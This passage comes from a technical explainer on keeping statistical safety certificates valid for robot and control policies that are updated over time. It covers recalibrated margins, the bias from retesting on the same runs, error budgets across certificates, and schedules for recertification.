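The 2025 work also included a simulation of a car near a pedestrian, with a target coverage of 90%, where coverage is the share of runs in which the pedestrian stays within the margin. With a threshold calibrated only once, coverage fell to nearly zero. With recalibration after every update but no allowance, it also fell close to zero at first, then recovered once the policy stopped changing. The corrected method met the target throughout. In the June 2026 paper's maze with 17 obstacles, where the target was also 90%, coverage was 67% for a single calibration, 87% for recalibration without the allowance and 99.8% for the corrected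 method. All three methods avoided every obstacle, even though the first two missed the coverage target.

The method's weak point is κ, which depends on how strongly an unknown system reacts to a policy change. Its general formula grows exponentially with the length of the run. The simple update requires κ to be below 1, and the proof that the margins settle requires it to be below 1/3, which the drone example doesn't satisfy. The first margin must also be safe before any data are collected. The guarantee covers only reactions to the policy, so it doesn't cover a pedestrian who becomes less careful for other reasons.

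Such loops also occur outside robotics. *Performative Risk Control* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) recalibrates repeatedly for models whose deployment changes the data they later receive, and tests this on credit default prediction.

### Test runs that shape the next policy

Updates can also invalidate a certificate when the environment doesn't react to them. Suppose a policy fails from 10 of 1,000 starting states. The developer studies the ten failures, retrains the policy and repeats the test from the same states until every run succeeds. The Clopper-Pearson formula then gives a failure probability of at most 0.3%. But the new policy may have learned to handle only those ten states, and could still fail from 1% of the others.

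The correction for choosing among several policies assumes a list of candidates that does not depend on the test runs. Whether such a list exists depends on what the developer learns from each test. Over ten rounds with the same 1,000 runs, there are three cases:

- If the developer learns only whether all the runs succeeded, and stops at the first success, there are at most ten candidates. The corrected bound is 0.53%.
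- If the developer also sees the number of failures and lets it influence training, the tenth policy could be any of about 1,001⁹ candidates. The corrected bound is 6.3%.
- If the developer sees the failed runs themselves, the number of possible policies is so large that no useful bound remains.

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, face this problem when they use data from a safe policy to choose a bolder one. They can estimate any candidate's risk by weighting each recorded action by the ratio of its probability under the candidate to its probability under the safe policy. But choosing the boldest candidate with an acceptable estimated risk favours candidates whose estimates are too low by chance.

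Instead, they order the candidates by a cap on this ratio, which SPoRt also limits. They raise the cap gradually from the safe end and stop before the estimated risk, plus a safety margin, first exceeds the limit. They exclude bolder candidates beyond that point, even if the estimated risk falls below the limit again. The guarantee requires the result to be stable when one data point changes and assumes that the environment does not change. It limits the average loss per action. For a specification that covers a whole run, each weight would be the product of the ratios at every step, so the weights would become as extreme as SPoRt's bound.

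### An error budget for repeated certificates

Drawing fresh runs for every test removes the dependence on earlier results, but every new certificate still adds its own chance of being false. In the maze experiment, each update had a confidence of 95%, so the guaranteed confidence that all 19 updates were valid is only 38%.

An error budget fixes the total error rate in advance. If the number of certificates is known, as when choosing among several policies, the developer can divide the total equally among them. If the number of updates is unknown, the developer can give the j-th certificate an error rate of 5% / (j(j + 1)). These rates add up to at most 5%, however many updates there are. The next table shows how many clean runs are needed to keep the bound at 0.3%.

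| Certificate | Permitted error rate | Runs needed if none fails |
|---|---|---|
| Single certificate, no budget | 5% | 998 |
| 1st | 2.5% | 1,228 |
| 10th | 0.045% | 2,562 |
| 100th | 0.0005% | 4,066 |
| 1,000th | 0.000005% | 5,596 |

The thousandth certificate takes less than five times as many runs as the first, so the budget adds little work in a simulator. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use the same principle in the June 2026 paper, where they add up the error rates of all the updates in their proof that the margins settle.

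Policy-ratio bounds grow much faster because the ratios multiply. Suppose each version of a policy gives any action at most 1.01 times the probability that the previous version gave it. After 20 versions, a violation bound of 0.9% over 21 steps grows to 59%. The developer can avoid some of this growth by comparing each version directly with the tested one, because successive small changes may partly cancel.

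### When to recertify

Engineers can recertify on a schedule, after an alarm, or after every update. Each choice relies on a different assumption about how fast the policy or the environment changes.

| Recertify | Assumption | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| On a schedule | The failure probability rises no faster than a known rate | A sudden change soon after a test |
| On an alarm | A harmful change shows up in the monitored data before it does much damage | Small errors, quick accidents, new starting states |
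| On every update | Nothing important changes between updates | Wear, weather, changes made by other people |

If a test bounds the failure probability at 0.3%, the maximum allowed is 1%, and wear adds at most 0.05 percentage points a day, the certificate lasts 14 days before it needs renewal. The test doesn't measure the wear rate, which has to come from maintenance records or knowledge of the parts.

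Alarms need no such rate, but the machine keeps running under a false certificate until an alarm goes off. They suit changes that are large and cause harm slowly. After an alarm, the machine needs a safe way to stop or a fallback policy to use while the new test runs.

Recertifying on every update suits changes that the developer makes. When the system has an explicit model, *Incremental Runtime Verification of Probabilistic Systems* shows how to save time by reusing results from earlier analyses. In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) argues that training a policy first and verifying it afterwards is brittle in dynamic environments. Delgrange proposes that an agent continually recalibrate its world model and accept a policy update only if it is an improvement under every model that fits the data. A delivery robot could then refuse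 a shortcut that its model predicts is safe if it has never observed the forklift traffic there. This is a research agenda, and Delgrange notes that existing methods of this kind need a lot of data and do not scale to general state spaces.

These options can be combined, for example by testing after every update and every two weeks, and running a monitor in between. All the tests then share one error budget. The version with the rates 5% / (j(j + 1)) works even though the number of alarms is unpredictable.

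The length of the test limits all three. A thousand real runs at five minutes each take about three and a half days of continuous operation. If the failure probability rises during that time, the failure count reflects its average over the test and understates its value at the end. At the wear rate above, the difference is less than 0.1 percentage points. If the environment changes substantially within a day, the certificate would be out of date before the test finished.
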